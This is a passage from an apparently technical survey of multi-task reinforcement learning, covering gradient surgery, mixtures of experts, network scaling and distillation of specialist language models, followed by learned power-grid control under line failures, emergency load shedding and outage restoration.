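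Training more policies takes more compute. Ge and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one graphics processor to train a single robot-arm policy for a million steps, while grouping the tasks took about a second. Storing several small robot policies is easy, but storing several large language models is harder. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. They don't fit on the accelerators together, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and loads one at a time.

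### Editing conflicting gradients

The alternative is to reduce interference inside a single network. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which edits the tasks' gradients before combining them. If two gradients have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and likewise for g₂. Take the two conflicting gradients used earlier, g₁ = (4, 1) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Their dot product is −7, and their squared lengths are 17 and 5, so

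g₁′ = (4, 1) + (7/5)(−2, 1) = (1.2, 2.4)

g₂′ = (−2, 1) + (7/17)(4, 1) ≈ (−0.35, 1.41)

The average of the edited gradients is about (0.42, 1.91). A small step along it raises the return on task 1 by 3.6 units and on task 2 by 1.1, whereas a step along the ordinary average raises the return on task 1 by 5 and lowers it on task 2 by 1.

This protection slows the rise in average return. If both steps have the same length, the edited one raises the two returns by 2.6 and 0.8 units, an average of 1.7, while the ordinary one raises the average by 2. A small step along the ordinary average gradient always raises the average return fastest.

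Yu and colleagues therefore argue that conflicting gradients do damage when one is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply, but not by themselves. Under those conditions, the step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than expected from the gradients. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, PCGrad raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

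PCGrad can also stop too early. If the gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), PCGrad edits both to zero, although a step along (1, 0) would still raise the average return. Yu and colleagues' convergence proof for two tasks allows this, but they consider it unlikely in practice because gradient estimates are noisy. With more than two tasks, the result depends on the order of the edits, which PCGrad chooses at random. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) cites the importance of this random order as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

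Later comparisons weakened the case for editing gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding up the tasks' losses, with standard regularization and stabilization techniques, worked as well as more complex methods or better. They suggest that many of these methods act partly as regularization. Most of them also need a separate gradient for every task, which takes more memory and time.

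### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts gives one policy several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes. Tasks that need different behavior can then use mostly different parameters. In Soft Modularization, the router weights and combines the modules for each task. MOORE trains its experts to represent different features of the situation, then combines them using information about the task.

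*MoE-Loco* (2025) measured the effect on a robot that walks on either two or four legs, using the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the gradients for climbing stairs on four legs and for walking on flat ground on two was −0.023 with an ordinary network and 0.046 with a mixture of experts. The change is in the right direction, but the gradients are almost perpendicular in both networks, so it is weak evidence of how much the conflict had reduced performance.

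Adding experts doesn't guarantee that they will specialize. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, trained policies on recorded data from up to 160 simulated control tasks. When they trained 40 experts and a router together, gradients conflicted more within the experts than in the corresponding layers of the original network, and performance barely improved.

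Training in stages worked much better. The first stage trained a shared network on all tasks. The second froze that network and trained each expert on its own small group of tasks. The third froze the experts as well and trained only the router. The result resembles a policy committee, except that the experts share most of their network and the router can blend them.

### Larger networks

Mixtures of experts often have more parameters than the networks they are compared with. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) tested whether size alone could explain the mixtures' advantage. They widened a plain network with three hidden layers until it had about as many parameters as Soft Modularization, MOORE or PaCo, which builds each task's parameters from a shared set. The plain network matched or outperformed the specialized designs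 on MT10 and MT50.

To compare only the network designs, McLean and colleagues left out extra training techniques that Soft Modularization and PaCo normally use. Their version of MOORE scored 83.2% on MT10, compared with 88.7% in the original work. The specialized methods may therefore do better when fully tuned.

Nearly all the benefit of using larger networks came from the critic. Cutting the width of the policy network from 1,024 to 200 made little difference as long as the critic stayed large, while shrinking the critic substantially lowered success. The small policy network could evidently represent all ten behaviors, so its capacity was not the main limit. A robot doesn't need the critic after training, so a larger critic doesn't increase the compute needed to run the policy.

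Further increases in size brought smaller gains. On MT10, the largest networks also had the most inactive neurons, a sign that a network may be losing its ability to learn. This hardly happened on MT50, which has 50 tasks. Both sets come from the Meta-World benchmark, whose tasks are short and fairly similar and give frequent rewards, so these findings may not apply to more varied tasks.

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks, including humanoid control and Atari games. Enlarging an ordinary critic made performance worse, so they used a design that keeps large networks stable, trained the critic to predict probabilities for ranges of returns, and gave the network a learned code for each task. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, their generalist matched the final performance of the best specialists with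 about a fortieth of the updates, then surpassed them. It also outperformed PCGrad.

The generalist's measured gap on these tasks was therefore negative. Specialists stopped benefiting from size at about 64 million parameters, but the generalist was still improving beyond 250 million.

### How much conflict scaling removes

In theory, a large enough network can remove all lasting conflict between tasks if the policy observes its context. One set of parameters can then match every specialist, and at that point every task's gradient is zero. Conflict may still slow training before it reaches that point. If the context is hidden, a larger network can't remove the conflict that comes from compromising between conditions.

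In a test with nine humanoid tasks, Nauman and colleagues found that conflicts became less frequent as their networks grew. The same happened in networks trained on a single task, so some of the conflict in small multi-task networks may not come from differences between tasks.

Kong and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Performance stopped improving at about 20 million parameters, and conflict increased with the number of tasks. A network with 173 million parameters scored 71.7 on 160 tasks, while one with 1.5 million scored 82.4 on 10 tasks. Kong and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate recorded actions, whereas Nauman and colleagues used trial and error and a critic designed to scale, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that extra parameters help only with a suitable network and training method.

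In large language models, direct conflict between tasks seems uncommon. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients in large-scale training usually agree or are close to perpendicular. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. With reinforcement learning, the parameter changes for different tasks had an average cosine similarity of about 0.00001. With training on example answers, the absolute value was at least 0.1, and some changes pointed in opposite directions.

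When the model learned the four tasks one after another, its accuracy on logic rose from 31% to 43% with reinforcement learning but fell to 9% when it trained on example answers. But perpendicular parameter changes don't prove that tasks never interfere, because whether a change harms another task depends on that task's gradient, not on the change that training for it would have produced.

These studies make gradient conflict a weaker explanation for a generalist's shortfall than it seemed in 2020, at least for large, well-designed networks that can observe the task. None of them gives a general figure for how much of the conflict scaling removes.

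### Distilling specialists into one language model

Developers of language models now often train specialists first and then combine them. The makers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then used on-policy distillation to transfer their skills to a single model. In this method, the student model writes its own answer to each prompt. The specialist for that subject then gives its probabilities for the next word, or part of a word, at every point in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities p toward the specialist's probabilities q by reducing

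Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where v runs over the possible next words. Copying the specialists' finished answers is simpler, but it doesn't teach the student how to continue after its own mistakes.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured how much of the specialists' gain survives in a model with 3 billion parameters. The "specialists" row uses a different model for each subject:

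| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 49% |
| Merged parameters | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 36% |
| Rebalanced distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83% |

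Merging parameters means adding the specialists' changes to the starting model, which requires no further training. Here it kept twice as much of the gain as ordinary distillation.

Gao and colleagues found that differences in answer length were a larger problem than contradictory advice from the specialists, which they had suspected first. The specialists differed strongly on only 0.62% of the words, and leaving out the words with the most disagreement made the student worse. Instruction-following prompts were 20% of the total but supplied only 1% of the words, because their answers averaged about 400 words or word parts, compared with 10,500 for the other subjects. Gao and colleagues gave the subjects equal weight, shifted weight toward those where the student differed most from the specialist, and updated the feedback as the student changed.

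They also distilled each specialist into a separate student, which kept 88% of the gain. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from distillation itself, and only about 5 percentage points came from using one student for all three subjects.

The right correction depends on the training setup. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found the opposite imbalance in Qwen3.5 models, where feedback on instruction following dominated the updates. Reducing that feedback's weight produced most of the improvement.

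Distillation is harder when specialists have moved far from their common starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six such specialists in a 35-billion-parameter model. Merging their parameters kept at most 42% of the average gain, and distilling from their finished answers kept 24%.

Their own method kept 97%. It starts the student from the average of all the models' parameters, which brings its likely next words closer to the specialists'. It then trains mainly on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original student doesn't, weighting every specialist equally. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. A short final stage merges in any specialist whose skills the student still lags far behind on, then distills again.

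The 97% is an average, and the losses were larger in some areas. In domain reasoning and in business tasks that require tools, the combined model lost about 15% of the specialist's gain. It scored 1.3 points above the perception specialist, which partly offset its shortfalls elsewhere. The final stage raised the overall average but lowered the domain-reasoning score from 69.7 to 68.8.

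## Faults that strike during operation

An adaptive robot can detect an icy floor and slow down, but a power line that will fail at noon may show no sign of it at 11 o'clock. If the grid can survive the failure only with preparation, the policy has to prepare every day, and it loses some return on each day when nothing fails.

Power grids are a good example because the loss of one line can bring down others. Operators can't direct power from a particular generator to a particular customer. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when a line drops out, its power spreads over the remaining lines and may overload them. If those lines then disconnect too, the failure can cascade into a blackout.

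### The N-1 rule and the price of preparation

Grid operators traditionally follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep operating normally after the loss of any one of its N components, such as a line or a power plant. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes how operators simulate what would happen if each line were lost in the hours ahead. Operators are now moving from checks every three hours to every 15 minutes, which leaves too little time to simulate every failure.

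The rule is a worst-case objective over single failures, so it doesn't account for how likely each one is. Operators can meet it by taking preventive action before any failure, such as running a more expensive power plant so that a vulnerable line carries less power. They can also take corrective action after a failure, such as rerouting power or cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

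In this made-up example, preparing for the loss of one line costs €2,000 an hour, and losing the line without preparation causes a blackout that costs €10 million:

| | Extra cost if the line holds | Extra cost if the line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Unprepared | €0 | €10,000,000 |

If the line fails in a given hour with probability p, the unprepared grid loses €10,000,000 × p on average. Preparation is cheaper when

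p > 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.02%

or about one failure every seven months. A policy that always prepares has an optimality gap of €2,000 in every hour without a failure, because a specialist for those hours would save the money. Memory can't close this gap if nothing the policy observes beforehand reveals the failure.

Corrective action raises the break-even probability. Suppose operators can respond to the failure by cutting off some customers, which costs €100,000 and prevents the blackout 90% of the time. A failure without preparation then costs an average of €100,000 + 0.1 × €10,000,000 = €1.1 million. Preparation is worthwhile only if p is above 0.18%, or about one failure every 23 days.

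The frequency of faults in training therefore matters. If the simulator disconnects this line once a day, a policy that maximizes its average return will learn to prepare for the disconnection. If the real line fails once in 10 years, that preparation wastes money, with or without corrective action.

### Training with and without attacks

Much of the research on learned grid control uses Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Agents control a simulated grid in five-minute steps, mostly by switching lines on and off or changing how lines connect inside substations. These actions cost almost nothing compared with paying power plants to change their output. In some versions, an opponent disconnects lines.

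Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO agents on a small grid with 14 substations, some with an opponent and some without. They then tested both kinds of agent in both settings. Each agent acts only when some line's load passes a threshold, which was 95% of capacity in the main experiment and 99% in a variant. The table shows averages over five training runs:

| Training | Threshold | Episodes completed without attacks | Time steps survived under attack |
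|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 95% | 78.6% | 4.7% |
| With attacks | 95% | 35.4% | 5.7% |
| Without attacks | 99% | 92.6% | 4.8% |
| With attacks | 99% | 68.0% | 7.0% |

At the 95% threshold, agents trained with attacks performed 43 percentage points worse in normal operation than agents trained without them, and one point better under attack. Most of that loss must have come from insufficient training rather than from preparing for attacks, because raising the threshold to 99% improved the attack-trained agents in both settings.

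Even at the higher threshold, the attack-trained agents' completion rate in normal episodes was 25 points lower than the other agents' rate. The two groups also used different training settings, such as the number of updates per batch of data, so the attacks may not explain all of this difference.

The opponent may also have been too strong for the agents to learn much from it. No agent completed an episode under attack, and van der Sar and colleagues cite other work in which losing certain lines made this grid almost impossible to operate.

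### Agents that prepare and agents that repair

Omnes and colleagues used a milder opponent on a larger grid, about a third of a standard 118-bus test system. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The opponent disconnected one of 10 lines for four hours each day, starting at a random time. It was more likely to choose lines carrying more than their usual load.

The tests covered four of the top agents from two L2RPN competitions. Only one of the competitions included the opponent. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than leaving the grid alone, 80 if it completes every scenario, and up to 100 if it also keeps operating costs low.

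| Agent | Opponent in its competition | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.2 | 19.1 |

The three agents from the competition with attacks did better than zenghsh3 even when there were no attacks. This doesn't prove that preparing for attacks doesn't reduce performance in their absence, because different teams built the agents and only one of the four, zenghsh3, came from a competition without an opponent.

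The choice between rl_agnet and lujixiang more closely resembles the made-up example. Without attacks, lujixiang scored 2.5 points more, helped by lower energy losses, but rl_agnet scored 16 points more when there were attacks. On these figures, rl_agnet has the higher average if daily attacks are present during more than about 14% of operation.

To measure prevention alone, Omnes and colleagues ran the agents without an opponent. At every step, they simulated the loss of each of the 10 lines and checked whether any other line would overload before the agent could respond. Their score puts 95% of the weight on the worst 20% of the lines, so it falls between an average and a worst-case score.

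The rl_agnet agent scored highest in almost all of the 24 week-long scenarios. For each of the 10 lines, a failure was less likely to cause an overload under rl_agnet than under a simple baseline agent. The other two agents from the competition with attacks were no better prepared than the baseline overall, although both had scored far higher in the competition. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely mostly on corrective action, which the test doesn't measure. Practice with outages can therefore make an agent robust without teaching it to prepare for them.

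### Preparing through the reward or by simulation

An agent can also learn to prepare for failures if the reward favors a grid layout that withstands them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents on a five-bus grid for keeping spare capacity on the lines, staying close to the default layout, and switching rarely. In the default layout no substation is split, so the grid stays fully meshed and is less vulnerable to disturbances.

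They trained policies with different weights on the three rewards and, for each training run, kept the one that kept the grid going longest. The table compares these policies with policies rewarded only for spare capacity. It shows how much of a simulated week they survived on average:

| Policy | No outages | Up to 2 outages a day | Up to 4 outages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewards | 94.8% | 97.7% | 90.3% |
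| Spare capacity only | 82.7% | 58.6% | 66.5% |

The three rewards increased survival even without outages, so preparing for outages had no downside by this measure. But the rewards conflicted with each other, because staying close to the default layout often left less spare capacity on the lines.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Choosing the best of several policies favors the three-reward method, since each run with a single reward produced only one policy. The tests also used only two scenarios, which may explain why the policies rewarded only for spare capacity survived longer with up to four outages a day than with up to two.

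*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter et al., 2025) adds a check for single-line failures when its agent chooses an action. The agent works on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines, and looks for a remedy when any line's load passes 90% of capacity. A neural network ranks the possible actions, and the agent simulates the top 10, both on the intact grid and after the loss of each line. It picks the action with the lowest worst-case load. If every action would leave the grid open to an overload after some failure, it picks the best action for the intact grid.

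The check excludes one line whose loss always causes a cascade. With the other 185 lines, it needs about 1,860 simulations per decision.

The check raised the average L2RPN score from 43.8 to 44.4 but lowered the median from 44.0 to 43.5. Scores varied by more than 3 points between random seeds, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Hassouna and colleagues' significance tests compare the agent with other methods, not with the same agent without the check.

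The effect is small, possibly because the agent runs the check only when a line is already heavily loaded. In quieter periods, it does nothing or returns the grid to its default layout, so it never looks for a better-protected layout in advance.

### Fast correction on a 300-bus grid

Better corrective action reduces the need for preparation. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a fault that leaves only seconds to respond. A short circuit can stall the motors of air conditioners, which then hold the voltage down after the short circuit ends. To let the voltage recover, a controller has to disconnect some customers (load shedding), but as few as possible.

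The controller acts every 0.1 seconds on the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid. At each step, it can shed up to 20% of the load at each of 46 buses. How much it should shed depends on the fault and on the state of the grid, including total demand and how easily the motors stall. Huang and colleagues argue that a single policy trained by domain randomization can fail when the grid's state differs greatly from the states it was trained on.

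Their remedy is a form of meta-learning in which the policy receives a short code that adjusts its behavior. It has three stages:

1. The day before, train the policy on several forecast states of the grid. Training alternates between finding the best code for each state and improving the policy with the codes fixed. This took 11.6 hours.
2. Shortly before operation, when the forecast is more accurate, search for the code that works best in simulation across many possible faults. This took 14 minutes on 1,152 processor cores.
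3. When a fault occurs, use the policy with that code. Each decision takes 0.009 seconds.

A similar search was too slow for Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, but it suits a grid because operators can forecast demand and generation. They can't forecast which fault will occur, so the code has to work for every likely fault.

Huang and colleagues trained the policy on four patterns of demand and generation and 18 faults. They tested it on 36 other grid states with 40 faults each, or 1,440 cases. It earned a higher return than an ordinary policy in 94.7% of these cases. In 88 cases, or 6%, it restored the voltage to the required standard and the ordinary policy did not.

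They also compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the grid to solve a new optimization problem at every step. MPC gives nearly optimal results here but needs 0.79 seconds per decision, about eight times the time available. It can still serve as a reference for estimating the optimality gap.

For one fault, the returns were −2,715 for the adapted policy, −2,742 for MPC and −25,833 for the ordinary policy. The adapted policy therefore had almost no measurable gap from MPC, while the ordinary policy's gap was about 23,000. Huang and colleagues report returns for only this fault, and the ordinary policy failed to restore the voltage after it, so that policy's usual gap could be much smaller.

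### Separate policies for emergencies

If normal operation and emergencies call for different behavior, engineers can train a policy for each. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peter and Korkali, 2024) applies this approach to a 14-bus grid with 20 lines. A general policy runs the grid until a line's load passes a threshold, when a critical policy with a larger neural network takes over.

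They removed every possible combination of one to five lines at the start of an episode and raised the load on the grid by 25%. An opponent could then disconnect more lines at every step. The table shows the average number of steps survived, out of 100:

| Lines removed at the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 95.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| No agent | 70.2 | 37.5 | 15.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

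The agent clearly helps, but Peter and Korkali did not test it against a single policy trained for both situations, so the benefit of having two policies is unknown. They also don't explain why the agent survived longer after losing five lines than after losing one.

The critical policy can only correct problems, because it takes control after a line has become heavily loaded. Any preparation has to come from the general policy. Switching between the two could also make the grid unstable, as in the earlier example of a robot's balance.

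Engineers can't train a separate policy for every fault, but policies for past faults may help with new ones. *Complementary Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Adaptive Control* (Ahmed, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) tested this on a simulated aircraft fuel system, in which a controller opens and closes valves between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced. A fault can slow the flow through a valve or make an engine burn more fuel.

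After a new fault, the controller first records how the system now behaves. It then briefly trains each policy in a library of earlier ones on this record and uses the resulting gradients to choose a new starting point for its own policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues from there. The library keeps the policies that differ most from one another, to improve the chance that one is relevant to the next fault.

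With three policies in the library, the controller began at about the same level as ordinary reinforcement learning but improved faster. With an empty library, it began slightly lower and then caught up. Ahmed and colleagues present these results only as learning curves for one simulated system.

A library requires training time and storage but doesn't change how the aircraft flies before a fault. The controller still has to learn while the fault is present, so the method works only if the aircraft can fly safely in the meantime.

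### Restoring power after an outage

After a blackout, the policy has to prepare for a different uncertainty, which is how much power local sources will supply. A neighborhood cut off from the main grid may have only solar panels, a wind turbine, a battery and a small fuel-burning generator. If the policy reconnects too many customers while the wind is strong, it may have to cut them off again when the wind drops.

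Ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, trained a policy to restore 15 critical loads, such as hospitals, on a 13-bus system. The policy has six hours and makes a decision every five minutes. Their meta-learning method tries random changes to the policy in each training task and repeatedly moves it toward those that raise the return, so the simulator doesn't have to supply gradients. The method then averages the results across tasks to find a good starting point for new ones.

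On new tasks, the policy needed two to four episodes of adaptation, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning. In five of six test tasks, it began with a higher return than a policy without meta-learning, and in all six it finished with a higher one. The table shows averages over 15 test scenarios:

| Method | Load restored | Average outage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free meta-learning | 96% | 135 minutes |
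| MPC | 82% | 185 minutes |
| Starting from the previous task's policy | 68% | 230 minutes |
| Gradient-based meta-learning | 44% | 204 minutes |

In one scenario that ul Abdeen and colleagues examined closely, MPC reconnected many customers early and later had to cut some off. The meta-learned policy stored surplus wind power in the battery and reconnected customers more gradually. If the wind holds up, this gradual approach leaves some customers without power longer than necessary.

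Another experiment shows when such caution is worthwhile. With perfect forecasts of wind and sun, MPC had a return of 19.98, compared with 18.95 for a learned policy without meta-learning. The two were about equal when the forecasts were off by 5%. At an error of 25%, MPC's return was 12.86 and the learned policy's was 16.64. But ul Abdeen and colleagues trained a separate policy for each level of error, so the experiment doesn't show how well one policy would handle them all.

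The tasks also differ from one another less than real outages do. Customer demand varies between tasks, but the network stays the same, and engineers have already reconfigured it before the policy takes over.

### Simultaneous faults and real grids

Most of these studies test the loss of one line at a time, but a storm can bring down several neighboring lines within minutes. A grid that satisfies the N-1 rule may not survive losing two. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of failed lines grows. Hassouna and colleagues' grid has 186 possible single-line failures, 17,205 pairs and more than a million groups of three.

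Peter and Korkali did test simultaneous failures, but on a grid small enough to try every combination of up to five lines. They also treated all combinations of the same size equally, whereas in a storm, nearby lines are more likely to fail together.

All the results come from simulations. Van der Sar and colleagues call the difference between the L2RPN test grids and real grids a significant challenge. For example, the usual simulations allow fewer ways to connect lines inside a substation than real grids do. Omnes and colleagues' opponent could attack only 10 lines, so an agent could do well without protecting the rest of the grid.

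The simulated faults may also be much more frequent than real ones. Daily outages give a policy plenty of practice but can teach it to prepare more than is worthwhile. One solution is to train with frequent faults but reduce their weight in the objective to match their real frequency, as importance sampling does in evaluation. Operators would also need to know what preparation costs in normal operation. None of these grid studies compares the monetary costs of agents that differ only in whether they prepare.
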